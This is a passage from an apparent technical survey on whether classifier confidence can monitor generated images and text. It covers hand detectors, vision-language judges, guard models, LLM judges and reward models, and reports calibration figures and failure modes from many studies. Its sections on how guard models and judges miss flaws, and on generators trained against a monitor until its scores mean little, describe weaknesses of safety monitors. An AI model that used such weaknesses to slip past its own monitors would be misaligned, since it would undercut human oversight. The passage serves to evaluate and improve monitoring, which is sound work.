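| Half cats and half dogs, confidence 1.0 | 0.69 | 0 | 2.00 |
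| Half cats and half dogs, confidence 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.44 |
| All cats, confidence 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last generator gets the lowest possible score because it lacks variety, even though every picture may be perfect. Only H(*y*|*x*) depends on how clear the individual pictures are, so this is the part that matters for a monitor.

Salimans and colleagues compared the Inception Score with human judgment. They showed paid online annotators an even mix of real CIFAR-10 pictures and pictures from their best generator, and the annotators sorted 78.7% correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.4% when the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated pictures by Inception Score, so high-scoring pictures were harder to tell from real ones. But the annotators probably missed many flaws, since the researchers themselves sorted more than 95% correctly, and annotators got better at pointing out flaws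 after getting feedback on their mistakes.

The ImageNet pictures from the same study suggest that the score could miss anatomical errors. The generator drew recognisable fur, eyes and noses but did not combine them into animals with realistic anatomy. A malformed animal can still have many of the cues that identify an object. Salimans and colleagues say the score measures the "objectness" of an image, and they suggest that people also respond mainly to those cues.

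Barratt and Sharma accept that the score often agrees with human judgement, but they found that low entropy is an unreliable sign of a good picture. Inception's predictions had an average entropy of 1.97 bits on real ImageNet photographs, 4.66 bits on real CIFAR-10 photographs and 6.51 bits on random pixels. By this measure, the CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. One reason is that ImageNet divides cats into several breeds, so the probability for a cat picture is split among them. Two versions of Inception with almost the same accuracy also gave the same CIFAR-10 photographs different scores, 9.7 and 10.9.

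Barratt and Sharma created a set of artificial pictures with a nearly perfect score. They started with random pixels, chose a category, and repeatedly nudged each pixel in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for that category. They used the next category for each new picture, which gave the set variety. The set scored 986, while real ImageNet photographs scored about 64. When they started instead from pictures made by a generator trained on CIFAR-10, the altered pictures scored 900 but looked no more natural than before.

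An ordinary generator doesn't search for such pictures, but Salimans and colleagues had already warned that directly optimising the score would produce them. Barratt and Sharma add that choosing between generators by their scores also favours them. A developer who trains a generator to raise a monitor's confidence may therefore make that confidence less informative.

### Hand detectors as judges of hands

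Using a hand detector avoids some of these problems because the detector at least looks at the right part of the picture. Yang and colleagues chose MediaPipe confidence as a quality measure because of how the program handles bad input. By their account, it places its 21 points even when a hand is blurry or missing, but with lower confidence. They also measured how far the finger proportions were from those in the training images:

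| Generator and training images | Average confidence | Share at 0.9 or more | Error in proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, real hands | 0.43 | 25% | 0.037 |
| Same, with finger positions added | 0.69 | 44% | 0.029 |
| Diffusion model, synthetic hands | 0.70 | 55% | 0.015 |
| Same, with finger positions added | 0.73 | 60% | 0.028 |

Adding finger positions improved every measure for StyleGAN2. For the diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, it raised confidence slightly but made the proportions worse. Yang and colleagues suspect that when a hand is unclear, MediaPipe defaults to the shape of a normal hand and places the points in plausible proportions. If so, a check based on those points could rate an unrecognisable hand above a clear one with slightly wrong fingers.

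In *Hand1000*, average MediaPipe confidence differs little between generators. Stable Diffusion's hands, which the researchers call "deformed and chaotic", had an average confidence of 0.895, compared with 0.948 for the researchers' own method. *Hand1000* also measures the distance between the features of generated and real hand crops, where smaller is better. Further training of Stable Diffusion raised its confidence to 0.913 but increased this distance from 109 to 123, so its hands improved on one measure and worsened on the other.

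Both studies also used MediaPipe to help train their generators as well as to score the output. Yang and colleagues used it to get finger positions from real photographs, and the Hand1000 researchers fed its features into their generator. The generators may have learned to draw hands that get high confidence scores from MediaPipe but aren't necessarily better. Neither study compared the confidence scores with human ratings.

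Averages can also hide the worst cases. *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026) reports an average MediaPipe confidence of 0.965 on real hands and 0.932 on synthetic ones, but only for hands that MediaPipe found. It missed many of the real hands, which were gloved. Of the hands it found, 99.7% of the synthetic ones and 94.7% of the real ones passed a loose anatomy check, which only required all 21 points to lie inside the picture and every finger to have some length. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that a hand is well formed.

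### Malformed hands that keep their confidence

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison between a task classifier and a flaw detector in *HandCraft*. They built a program that finds malformed hands in generated pictures and redraws them. The program has to locate each hand, so they first tested whether MediaPipe could locate malformed ones. MediaPipe returned points for every hand in 500 randomly chosen pictures with malformed hands. A monitor that raised an alarm only when MediaPipe found no hand would have missed all 500 pictures.

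This result comes from a version of MediaPipe that estimates the pose of the whole body. Qin and colleagues explain that it infers the hand's position from other body parts, so a normal arm can make up for a ruined hand. The hand-only version, which starts by detecting a palm, might have missed some of the ruined hands. The researchers also report only that MediaPipe returned points, and did not measure their accuracy.

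They then compared two confidence scores. Pose confidence is MediaPipe's average confidence in the points of a hand. Classifier confidence is how sure a detector is that a hand is normal. The detector is YOLOv8, a general object detector that they trained further to tell malformed hands from normal ones. To get malformed examples, they took photographs from HaGRID, a collection of hand gestures, and had Stable Diffusion redraw the hands. They then picked out 60,000 pictures in which the redrawn hands were clearly malformed.

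Seven people rated the naturalness of hands in 200 repaired pictures from 1 to 5. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with pose confidence and 0.82 with classifier confidence, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring these figures suggests that pose confidence accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings and classifier confidence for about two thirds.

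The gap was even clearer on 1,000 realistic pictures with malformed hands, which the researchers scored before and after different repairs:

| Treatment of the malformed hands | Pose confidence | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| ControlNet, guided by hand pose | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| ControlNet, guided by image regions | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| HandRefiner | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| HandCraft | 0.79 | 0.25 |

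Judged by MediaPipe's pose confidence, three of the four repairs made the hands worse. A rule that flags confidence below 0.6 would, on average, have passed the untouched hands and flagged the ones HandRefiner had repaired. The trained classifier, by contrast, gave the untouched hands the lowest score. MediaPipe was not trained to tell good hands from bad ones, and its confidence hardly reflects the difference here.

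The test design probably makes the trained classifier look better than it is. Qin and colleagues made the test flaws the same way as the training flaws, by having Stable Diffusion redraw hands in HaGRID photographs, so a score of 0.00 on those flaws does not show that the classifier would catch a malformed hand from another generator. The classifier may also have learned to recognise traces of redrawing, because its normal examples seem to have been untouched photographs. That would help explain why even the best repairs averaged only 0.25, since the repair programs redraw the hand too. Traces of redrawing can't fully explain the scores, though, because all 200 pictures that people rated were redrawn and the classifier's scores still followed the ratings closely.

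Those ratings covered only repaired pictures, so the correlations don't directly measure how well either score separates malformed hands from normal ones. The study gives no AUROC or error rate at a threshold. HandCraft's scores may be too high, because HandCraft makes several versions of each repair and keeps the one that scores best on the researchers' metrics. This selection doesn't affect the comparison between the untouched hands and the other repairs.

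In one of their smaller experiments, the researchers turned off the step in which HandCraft mirrors its template, when necessary, so that a left hand goes on a left arm. Pose confidence fell only from 0.79 to 0.77, and classifier confidence stayed at 0.25. The researchers don't report how many hands ended up on the wrong arm, so the effect on each one could be larger. Turning off the step that puts the template in the right place had a much stronger effect, cutting pose confidence to 0.38 and classifier confidence to 0.00.

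### A detector trained on pairs of hands

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues ran their flaw detector, HandEval, on flaws from generators that had not supplied its training examples. The training data paired real hands with spoiled ones, and the researchers varied the damage by running HandRefiner at three strengths. The weakest setting produced badly distorted hands with realistic skin, and the strongest produced more accurate shapes with unrealistic skin.

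Because HandEval learned only from "good" and "bad" hands, the researchers needed to check that its score also ranks the hands in between. They collected 100 pictures from ten generators, including DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1, and eight experts rated the hands. After removing outlying ratings, they compared the averages with HandEval and with existing models that rate image quality:

| Model | Correlation with experts, single pictures | Correlation, averages of ten generators |
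|---|---|---|
| HandEval | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Q-Align | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| CLIPIQA, further trained on the hand pairs | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| CLIPIQA | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| PickScore | 0.00 | −0.23 |

DeQA-Score was the best of the general quality models. PickScore predicts which picture people will prefer overall, and its scores were unrelated to hand quality. Training CLIPIQA on the hand pairs improved it by about 0.1, so the labelled flaws also helped a different model.

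The second column is higher for most models because errors on single pictures partly cancel out when averaged. That column is useful for choosing a generator, although ten averages are few data points. The first column is the relevant one for a monitor, and even HandEval's correlation of 0.67 there leaves more than half of the variation in the experts' ratings unexplained. Qin and colleagues' classifier reached 0.82. The two studies used different pictures and raters, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a lower correlation would be unsurprising when the flaws come from unfamiliar generators.

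The researchers did not include MediaPipe confidence in the comparison, so the test does not show how much HandEval improves on it. HandEval depends on MediaPipe to crop the hands and supply the 21 points, which raise the correlation from 0.63 to 0.67. If a hand is so malformed that MediaPipe can't find it, HandEval can't score it, so the monitor needs a separate rule for such hands.

Wang and colleagues also used HandEval to train a generator, so Salimans and colleagues' warning applies here. They adjusted SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, to produce hands with higher HandEval scores, and the average rose from 2.31 to 3.66 on the scale of 1 to 5. The generator might have learned to raise its scores without producing better hands, so the increase alone is weak evidence of improvement. However, when people compared three versions of the generator, they chose this one's hands 56.9% of the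 time and the original's 19.2%. The hands therefore did improve, but HandEval would no longer be an independent monitor for that generator.

### Vision-language models as judges

A hand detector misses flaws such as a chair with five legs or a shadow pointing towards the sun. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, could in principle check for any visible flaw. HandEval is a specialised model of this kind. Two 2026 studies tested general models with no special training for the task.

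Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SALART-VQA*, collected 475 generated pictures with one obvious flaw each, such as an extra finger, a body part that merges with another, or an impossible reflection. They found 356 of these among about 13,000 pictures, mostly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2, and made the other 119 by redrawing one body part in a generated picture. They matched the first group with 356 real photographs of similar scenes, and kept the 119 originals from before the redrawing. They then asked 20 models whether a picture contained an obvious flaw:

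| Model | Flawed pictures caught | Real photographs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 50.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 100% |
| People | 100% | 99.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro detected nearly every flaw but also flagged half of the real photographs as flawed. GPT-5.4 produced no false alarms, mainly because it almost never flagged any image. Sixteen of the 20 models detected fewer than half of the flaws. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the best balance between detecting flaws and avoiding false alarms, although it is smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

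Models that correctly flagged a picture as flawed had not always identified the flaw. The researchers asked three further multiple-choice questions about which part of the picture was wrong, which box contained it and which description fitted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all four questions correctly for only 53.3% of the flawed pictures.

The researchers measured the false-alarm rates on real photographs, but an output monitor would see only generated pictures. They did not ask the yes-or-no question about the 119 unedited generated pictures, because those might contain other small flaws. They did ask the three further questions, for which the right answer was always "none of these". Claude Opus 4.6 got all three right for 96.3% of the real photographs but only 0.8% of the unedited generated pictures. This isn't a normal false-alarm rate, because the listed options may have prompted the model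 to find something wrong. But the large difference suggests that a model that passes every real photograph could still flag many sound generated pictures.

#### What a "no" can hide

The study records the models' answers but not their probabilities, so it can't show whether the models were less confident when they missed a flaw. It does offer indirect evidence that a model can have useful information about a flaw even when it answers "no". Qwen3.5-35B said "yes" to only 20.6% of the flawed pictures but chose the right description of the flaw for 51.6%, where guessing among the five options would give about 20%. For most of those pictures, it had answered "no" when asked whether there was a flaw. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the yes-or-no question partly tests how ready a model is to commit to an answer.

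A monitor could deal with this by reading the probability of "yes" and choosing its own threshold, as HandEval does with "good" and "bad". For GPT-5.4, this might catch more flaws but also raise some false alarms. How well it would work depends on whether the probability of "yes" is higher for flawed pictures than for unflawed ones, which the study did not measure.

#### Scores that don't move

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) asked models for quality scores instead of yes-or-no answers. For the generated pictures in their benchmark, they had Gemini 3 Pro Image produce a good picture for each of 750 prompts and then edit it to introduce an error. Some errors were physical impossibilities or misspelled signs. Others left the picture well formed but did not match the prompt, such as a blue car instead of a red one. The judging models received the prompt,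 so unlike a hand detector, they had the information to notice these mismatches. Human reviewers separated the real errors from harmless edits that should not affect the score.

The researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. The ranges below cover the four models. A good judge would have a low figure in the first column and a high one in the second:

| Method of judging | Unaffected by a real error | Unaffected by a harmless edit |
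|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 46–55% | 55–68% |
| Separate scores for named qualities | 33–47% | 43–60% |
| Choosing the better of two pictures, by named qualities | 18–26% | 11–19% |

When the models gave a single overall score, about half of the errors left it unchanged. The changes that did occur are weak evidence of detection, because harmless edits also changed the score 32% to 45% of the time. For each model, the score changed only 8 to 14 percentage points more often after a real error than after a harmless edit. When the models were asked for separate scores, they changed their scores more often after both errors and harmless edits, so this difference stayed about the same. The researchers also counted any change in score as a detection, apparently including increases.

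Comparing two pictures worked much better for finding real errors. The models failed to pick the good picture in at most about a quarter of cases, but they rarely called a tie when the edit was harmless. An output monitor usually has no good version to compare with. It could compare several attempts at the same prompt, but the best of them might still be flawed.

Errors in physical plausibility were the hardest to detect, with both scores and comparisons. More reasoning did not reliably help, and when models scored generated pictures one at a time, the highest reasoning setting did worse than the middle one. Khan and colleagues also read the explanations that Gemini wrote with its scores. Some mentioned an error that the score did not reflect, so checking the explanations too would catch slightly more flaws than using the scores alone.

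The models write these quality scores as part of their answers, and the main results don't include the probabilities the models assigned to them. The tests therefore show how often a flaw changes a judge's rating, but not whether it lowers the judge's confidence in that rating. Both studies used models from the first half of 2026, so newer models may detect more flaws.

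## Tests on generated text

Researchers can easily corrupt text in a known way and check whether a classifier's confidence falls. For example, sorting the words of a sentence alphabetically keeps every word but destroys the meaning. The main tests of this kind used human-written sentences and small single-task models. Later studies use generated text and larger models, but they mostly examine harmful or incorrect content rather than malformed sentences.

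### Word salad

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) tested RoBERTa, a language model in the BERT family, after training it further for three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies another, whether two texts are paraphrases, and whether a film review is positive or negative.

They ruined the test sentences with nine kinds of edit. Some sorted, reversed or shuffled the words. Others deleted the half of the words that mattered least to the model's answer, or replaced them with random words or copies of an important word. One used an old type of translation program, trained on so little text that its output was ungrammatical. Paid annotators judged 80% to 100% of the edited sentences meaningless, depending on the edit, compared with 8% of the untouched ones.

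A meaningless sentence has no right answer, so Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model's confidence should fall to the level of guessing. That is 33% for the implication task, which has three answers, and 50% for the others. Instead, confidence hardly fell:

| Task and dataset | Confidence, normal text | Confidence, ruined text | Ruined text caught by a threshold | Ruined text caught by an extra class |
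|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implication (Multi-NLI) | 98.3% | 94.6% | 58% | 97% |
| Implication (SNLI) | 98.4% | 92.5% | 55% | 98% |
| Paraphrase (Quora questions) | 98.9% | 98.8% | 29% | 95% |
| Paraphrase (Microsoft corpus) | 98.4% | 97.8% | 37% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 99.8% | 99.1% | 36% | 96% |

When the researchers sorted the words alphabetically, the model also kept its original answer for at least 79% of the examples in every dataset.

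High confidence is sometimes reasonable here, since a shuffled film review still contains words like "boring" or "delightful", and a person could often guess what the reviewer thought. It is harder to justify on the implication task, where annotators who tried to reconstruct the ruined sentences gave the right answer only 35% of the time, compared with 77% for the originals. Whether or not the confidence is justified, it is of little use to a monitor, because a malformed sentence gets almost the same score as a sound one.

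An experiment by Gupta and colleagues helps explain this. They trained models only on shuffled sentences and tested them on normal ones. Accuracy on film reviews was 92%, only about two points lower than with normal training. The tasks barely require word order, so a model can learn them without becoming sensitive to it. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its categories.

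Several other models, trained on language in different ways, did no better. They mostly gave the same answers after the text was ruined, even those whose design should make them more sensitive to word order. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did this slightly more often than the smaller ones.

#### Training on ruined text

The last two columns of the table compare two remedies. The threshold method marks a text as invalid if the model's temperature-scaled confidence is too low. Gupta and colleagues chose the best threshold on separate examples, but it missed between 42% and 71% of the ruined texts. It also rejected some valid texts, and accuracy on normal Multi-NLI examples fell from 87.3% to 83.4%.

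The other remedy adds "invalid" to the list of possible answers and trains the model on ruined examples, so the task classifier also works as a flaw detector. The retrained model caught at least 95% of the ruined texts in every dataset and was 85.4% accurate on normal Multi-NLI examples. The test used the same nine kinds of edit as the training, so the results look better than they would on unfamiliar flaws, though the researchers say that training on one kind of edit can help with the others.

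They also tested an intermediate approach, in which the model learns to spread its probability evenly over the ordinary answers when the text is malformed. A confidence threshold then caught between 89% and 99% of malformed texts. Confidence can therefore flag malformed text, but only after the model has been trained on such text.

#### Questions cut to a word or two

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, had already found a similar problem by deleting words. Their method repeatedly removes the least important word from an input until removing another would change the model's answer. They applied it to models that answered questions about a passage or a picture, or judged whether one sentence implies another. On average, only about two words remained.

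In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was shortened to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across all the examples, shortening the input lowered confidence slightly on two of the tasks and raised it on the picture questions. People did much worse with the shortened inputs. Their score fell from 81% to 32% on the passage questions and from 76% to 41% on the picture questions.

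A search selected these inputs because the answer stayed the same, so they resemble the unrecognisable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved. Ordinary broken text might lower confidence more. The edits in the later study are better evidence on this point because shuffling and sorting involve no search.

Feng and colleagues also trained their models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed. The training only partly worked, since the search could still cut the passage questions to about five words on average, up from two before.

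Both studies used models that were small by current standards, each fine-tuned for a single task. A current language model instructed to look for malformed text might do much better. However, neither larger models nor a different pretraining method helped in 2021, so the problem may remain in classifiers built from newer models.

### Guard models

Guard models, which label prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, are among the most common classifiers for checking generated text. A guard model is a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible next word, but the monitor's score uses only the probabilities of the two label words.

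The monitor loses some information by keeping only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Suppose a guard model gives "safe" a probability of 0.06, "unsafe" 0.02, and all other words together 0.92. After the monitor drops the other words, "safe" has 0.06 / 0.08, or 0.75. The guard now looks fairly sure, although it was most likely to write something other than a label. On a badly garbled text, the discarded 0.92 might be a better warning than the score.

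In their 2024 study of guard models, Liu and colleagues ran a small test close to the word-salad experiments. They gave six guard models a prompt that consisted of a single space:

| Guard model | Probability of "safe" for a blank prompt | Probability of "safe" for the single word "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99.5% | 92.0% |
| Llama-Guard2 | 98.9% | 83.5% |
| Llama-Guard3 | 90.5% | 53.1% |
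| Llama-Guard | 75.5% | 18.2% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 16.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 9.5% |

WildGuard correctly classifies a blank prompt as harmless, and its confidence is reasonable, but a monitor that reads only this score could not detect that the text was empty. One word with no context also led three of the models to classify a prompt as unsafe with at least 80% confidence.

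#### How well guard models are calibrated

The main part of the study measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Six of the nine guard models could classify prompts, and their average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama-Guard. All nine could classify responses, with an average ECE from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a Llama model from the HarmBench project. The paper plots some of the models' scores for one set of prompts. Among those models, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard were the most clearly overconfident, and most of their answers had a confidence above 90%.

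ECE varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another. On jailbreak prompts, which people design to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard was good at telling safe from unsafe, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items caught with the share of flagged items that were unsafe.)

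Calibration also depended on which model had written the text. On responses to jailbreak prompts, Llama-Guard2 had an ECE of 5.8% when Qwen wrote the response and 39.4% when Zephyr did. Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the group of responses from each model was small. But the difference suggests that replacing the generator could make a monitor's threshold unreliable even if the guard model stays the same.

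Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining. Temperature scaling worked better for responses, lowering average ECE for eight of the nine models, usually by one to three points. It raised ECE for MD-Judge, which already had the lowest.

Contextual calibration worked better for prompts. It first records the guard's probabilities for a blank input, then divides the probabilities for every later input by them. Suppose a guard assigns a blank input 0.9 for "safe" and 0.1 for "unsafe", and assigns a real prompt 0.8 and 0.2. Division produces 0.89 and 2.0, which become 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling to sum to one. The answer changes from "safe" to "unsafe" because the prompt's original probability of "safe" was lower than the blank input's. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change a guard's accuracy.

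Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It lowered average ECE on prompts for five of the six models, by at most three points, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. The third method, batch calibration, estimates the guard's bias from a batch of unlabelled texts and was usually worse than contextual calibration on prompts. After the best correction, every guard model still had an average ECE above 10%.

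#### A guard that reconstructs the text

In their 2026 study, Lek and colleagues built LLaDA-Guard, which doesn't predict a label word. It hides some of the words in a text and measures how well it can fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. The score is the difference between two log-likelihoods:

*s* = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe)

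The probability of "unsafe" is then 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)). If the log-likelihoods are −40 and −42, *s* is 2 and the probability is 0.88.

They compared it with 12 other guard models on seven datasets. These are the results for the three strongest classifiers:

| Guard model | ECE | Average penalty (NLL) | Ranking of unsafe above safe (AUPRC) | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 8.8% | 0.33 | 92.7% | 87.9% |
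| WildGuard | 10.9% | 0.48 | 92.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 0.48 | 94.1% | 80.2% |

NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so it penalizes confident mistakes most. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores rank unsafe items above safe ones. Qwen3Guard had the best ranking but the worst calibration of the three. The last column covers harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a mosquito.

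Lek and colleagues also counted errors that a guard made with more than 90% confidence. These errors matter most for monitoring because no sensible threshold would flag them for human review. The paper plots the rates without listing them, but LLaDA-Guard's is low and Qwen3Guard's is substantially higher.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from reconstructing the text. LLaDA-Guard classified less accurately when the researchers had it predict a label word directly with the same weights, but they don't report this version's calibration.

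The reconstruction score might not reveal malformed text either. If shuffling the words in the example above lowered both log-likelihoods by 50, to −90 and −92, the difference would still be 2 and the probability of "unsafe" would still be 0.88. The subtraction cancels the effect of how strange the text is overall, much as softmax cancels the overall level of the logits. A monitor could use the two log-likelihoods separately, but they would measure something different from LLaDA-Guard's score.

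#### Scores that depend on the prompt

A guard model's score for a response can depend heavily on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the average probability the model assigned to the response being unsafe by 0.39 for Qwen3Guard, 0.29 for WildGuard and 0.10 for LLaDA-Guard. The increase was only 0.01 for ShieldGemma, which uses separate instructions for prompts and responses.

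Liu and colleagues saw the same effect with blank responses. Llama-Guard3 gave a blank response a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one. A score that changes this much with the prompt alone is hard to interpret as a sign of a flawed output.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also check text for flaws if a developer describes what to look for. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The model might check whether a summary agrees with an article, or pick the correct answer from two, so it can in principle catch text that is well formed but wrong.

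A monitor can get a confidence score from a judge in three common ways. It can read the token probability, which is the probability the judge assigns to its answer word. It can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. Or it can ask the same question several times and count how often the judge gives the same answer.

#### Confidence on hard questions

If confidence is a useful warning, a judge should be less confident on questions it often gets wrong. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions. In each pair, one answer is correct and the other is subtly wrong. The judges picked an answer and stated their confidence:

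| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 11.8% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 12.1% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 18.0% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 26.4% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.4% | 30.5% | 70% |

If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so the last column gives its average confidence. By this estimate, GPT-4o was about as confident as Qwen3-235B, although GPT-4o was right only half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have been less confident than the others, but still far too confident.

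The other ways of measuring confidence didn't improve GPT-4o's calibration. Its ECE was 45% with token probabilities and 47% when Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times. Repeated asking assigns high confidence to a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

#### Token probabilities

ECE shows that the scores are too high, but they could still be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested whether the token probability was lower when a judge's verdict was wrong. The judges read some evidence, wrote an analysis and gave a yes-or-no verdict in a fixed format.

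On three public datasets, the judges were mostly no less confident when they were wrong, and often slightly more confident. For GPT-4.1-mini, AUROC was 37% on machine-written summaries of news articles, 52% on general factual claims and 51% on scientific claims, where guessing would score 50%. For three Qwen3.5 models, it was between 33% and 49% on the first two datasets.

The scores also barely varied. More than 99% of GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities were above 0.999, including those for 95% of its wrong verdicts on the general claims. One likely reason is that the judge writes its verdict after an analysis that makes one answer nearly inevitable. The token probability then mainly shows that the verdict follows from the analysis, which may be wrong.

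Token probabilities did better on the company's own data, where GPT-4.1-mini checked generated text about job seekers and job adverts. AUROC was 72% for whether claims about a person matched their résumé, and 84% for whether the text mentioned relevant skills. It was 91% for whether the text made any claims about the person, but GPT-4.1-mini got that question wrong only about six times in 476, so this figure could easily be due to chance. Qi and colleagues don't explain why results were so much worse on the public datasets.

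Many developers cannot access these probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some settings, and for at most five candidate words, down from 20. According to Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 provides them only when its reasoning is turned off.

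#### Stated confidence

A monitor that cannot read token probabilities can still ask for a number. Hsiao asked ten judges whether pieces of text were faithful to their sources, using 2,700 examples from nine tasks. One version of the prompt only explained how to state confidence. Another also told the judge that it had been overconfident in the past, and asked it to argue for both answers before choosing. Here are some of the results:

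| Judge | Accuracy, plain prompt | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The accuracy figures average the judge's results on faithful and unfaithful texts. Newer judges were not consistently better calibrated than older ones from the same company. With the plain prompt, calibration error rose with each new Claude Sonnet model but fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4o looks much better here than on JudgeBench, probably in large part because it was right far more often.

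Calibration improved for all ten judges with the fuller prompt. When Hsiao tested the prompt's parts separately, nearly all of the improvement came from telling the judge that it had been overconfident. Asking it to argue both sides barely changed calibration on its own. This is an easy fix, but it also shows how much a judge's confidence depends on the wording of the prompt. A developer who edits a judge's instructions may need to choose a new threshold, even if the judge and the texts stay the same.

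Hsiao also compared stated confidence with token probabilities on four GPT models that judged summaries. On the qualities that human raters disagreed about most, token probabilities stayed more reliable for the older models, while stated confidence did for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The comparison covers one family of models, so the results may not apply to others.

#### Moving to a new kind of text

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges on answers in eight areas, including mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge. Two small language models wrote the answers, and each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. This setup is close to output monitoring because the probability concerns the generator's mistakes, not the judge's own.

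Eight of the judges were small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Their scores had an average AUROC of 61%, where 50% is chance, so they only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones. The judges were also measured by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a judge that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. The eight small judges averaged 0.41 and four somewhat stronger ones averaged 0.30, so both groups did worse than they would have by always outputting 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23, slightly better than that baseline.

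Afrin and Shihab then corrected each judge's scores with labelled answers from one area and applied the correction to another. For the eight small judges, the results were:

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Cases where it did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, labels from another area | −0.05 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from another area | −0.15 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new area | −0.17 | 9% |

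The constant that Platt scaling adds to the logit can correct a shift in the scores, but it also reflects how often answers were right in the area used for fitting. In a fifth of the fits, the method assigned almost the same probability to every answer, regardless of the judge's score. With the four stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another area made results worse in 55% of cases. Each test had only 24 answers, so individual cases are unreliable, but the averages cover hundreds of cases.

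A judge can be well calibrated in one area and badly calibrated in another, even if the share of correct answers is the same in both. Afrin and Shihab give an example. Suppose a judge scores half of all answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. In the old area, these groups are right 25% and 75% of the time, so the judge is perfectly calibrated. In the new area, the low-scoring group is right 75% of the time and the high-scoring group 25%. Half of the answers are still correct and the scores have the same distribution, but each score differs from its group's actual accuracy by 0.5. Only labelled examples from the new area could reveal this error.

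### Reward models

A reward model scores outputs so that developers can train a generator or choose the best of several attempts. A process reward model scores each step of a solution by estimating how likely the attempt is to end in a correct answer, so its score is a kind of confidence.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared these estimates with how often the attempts succeeded. The reward models were too optimistic, especially when a weaker language model had written the solution or when the problems came from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The paper attributes the effect of weaker models to the design of the reward models, which estimate success without regard to which model is solving the problem. Further training on measured success rates removed most of the bias.

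This pattern is unfortunate for a monitor because the score is most inflated for the weak generators and hard problems that produce the most mistakes. The ranking of the solutions might still be useful.

### The generator's own probabilities

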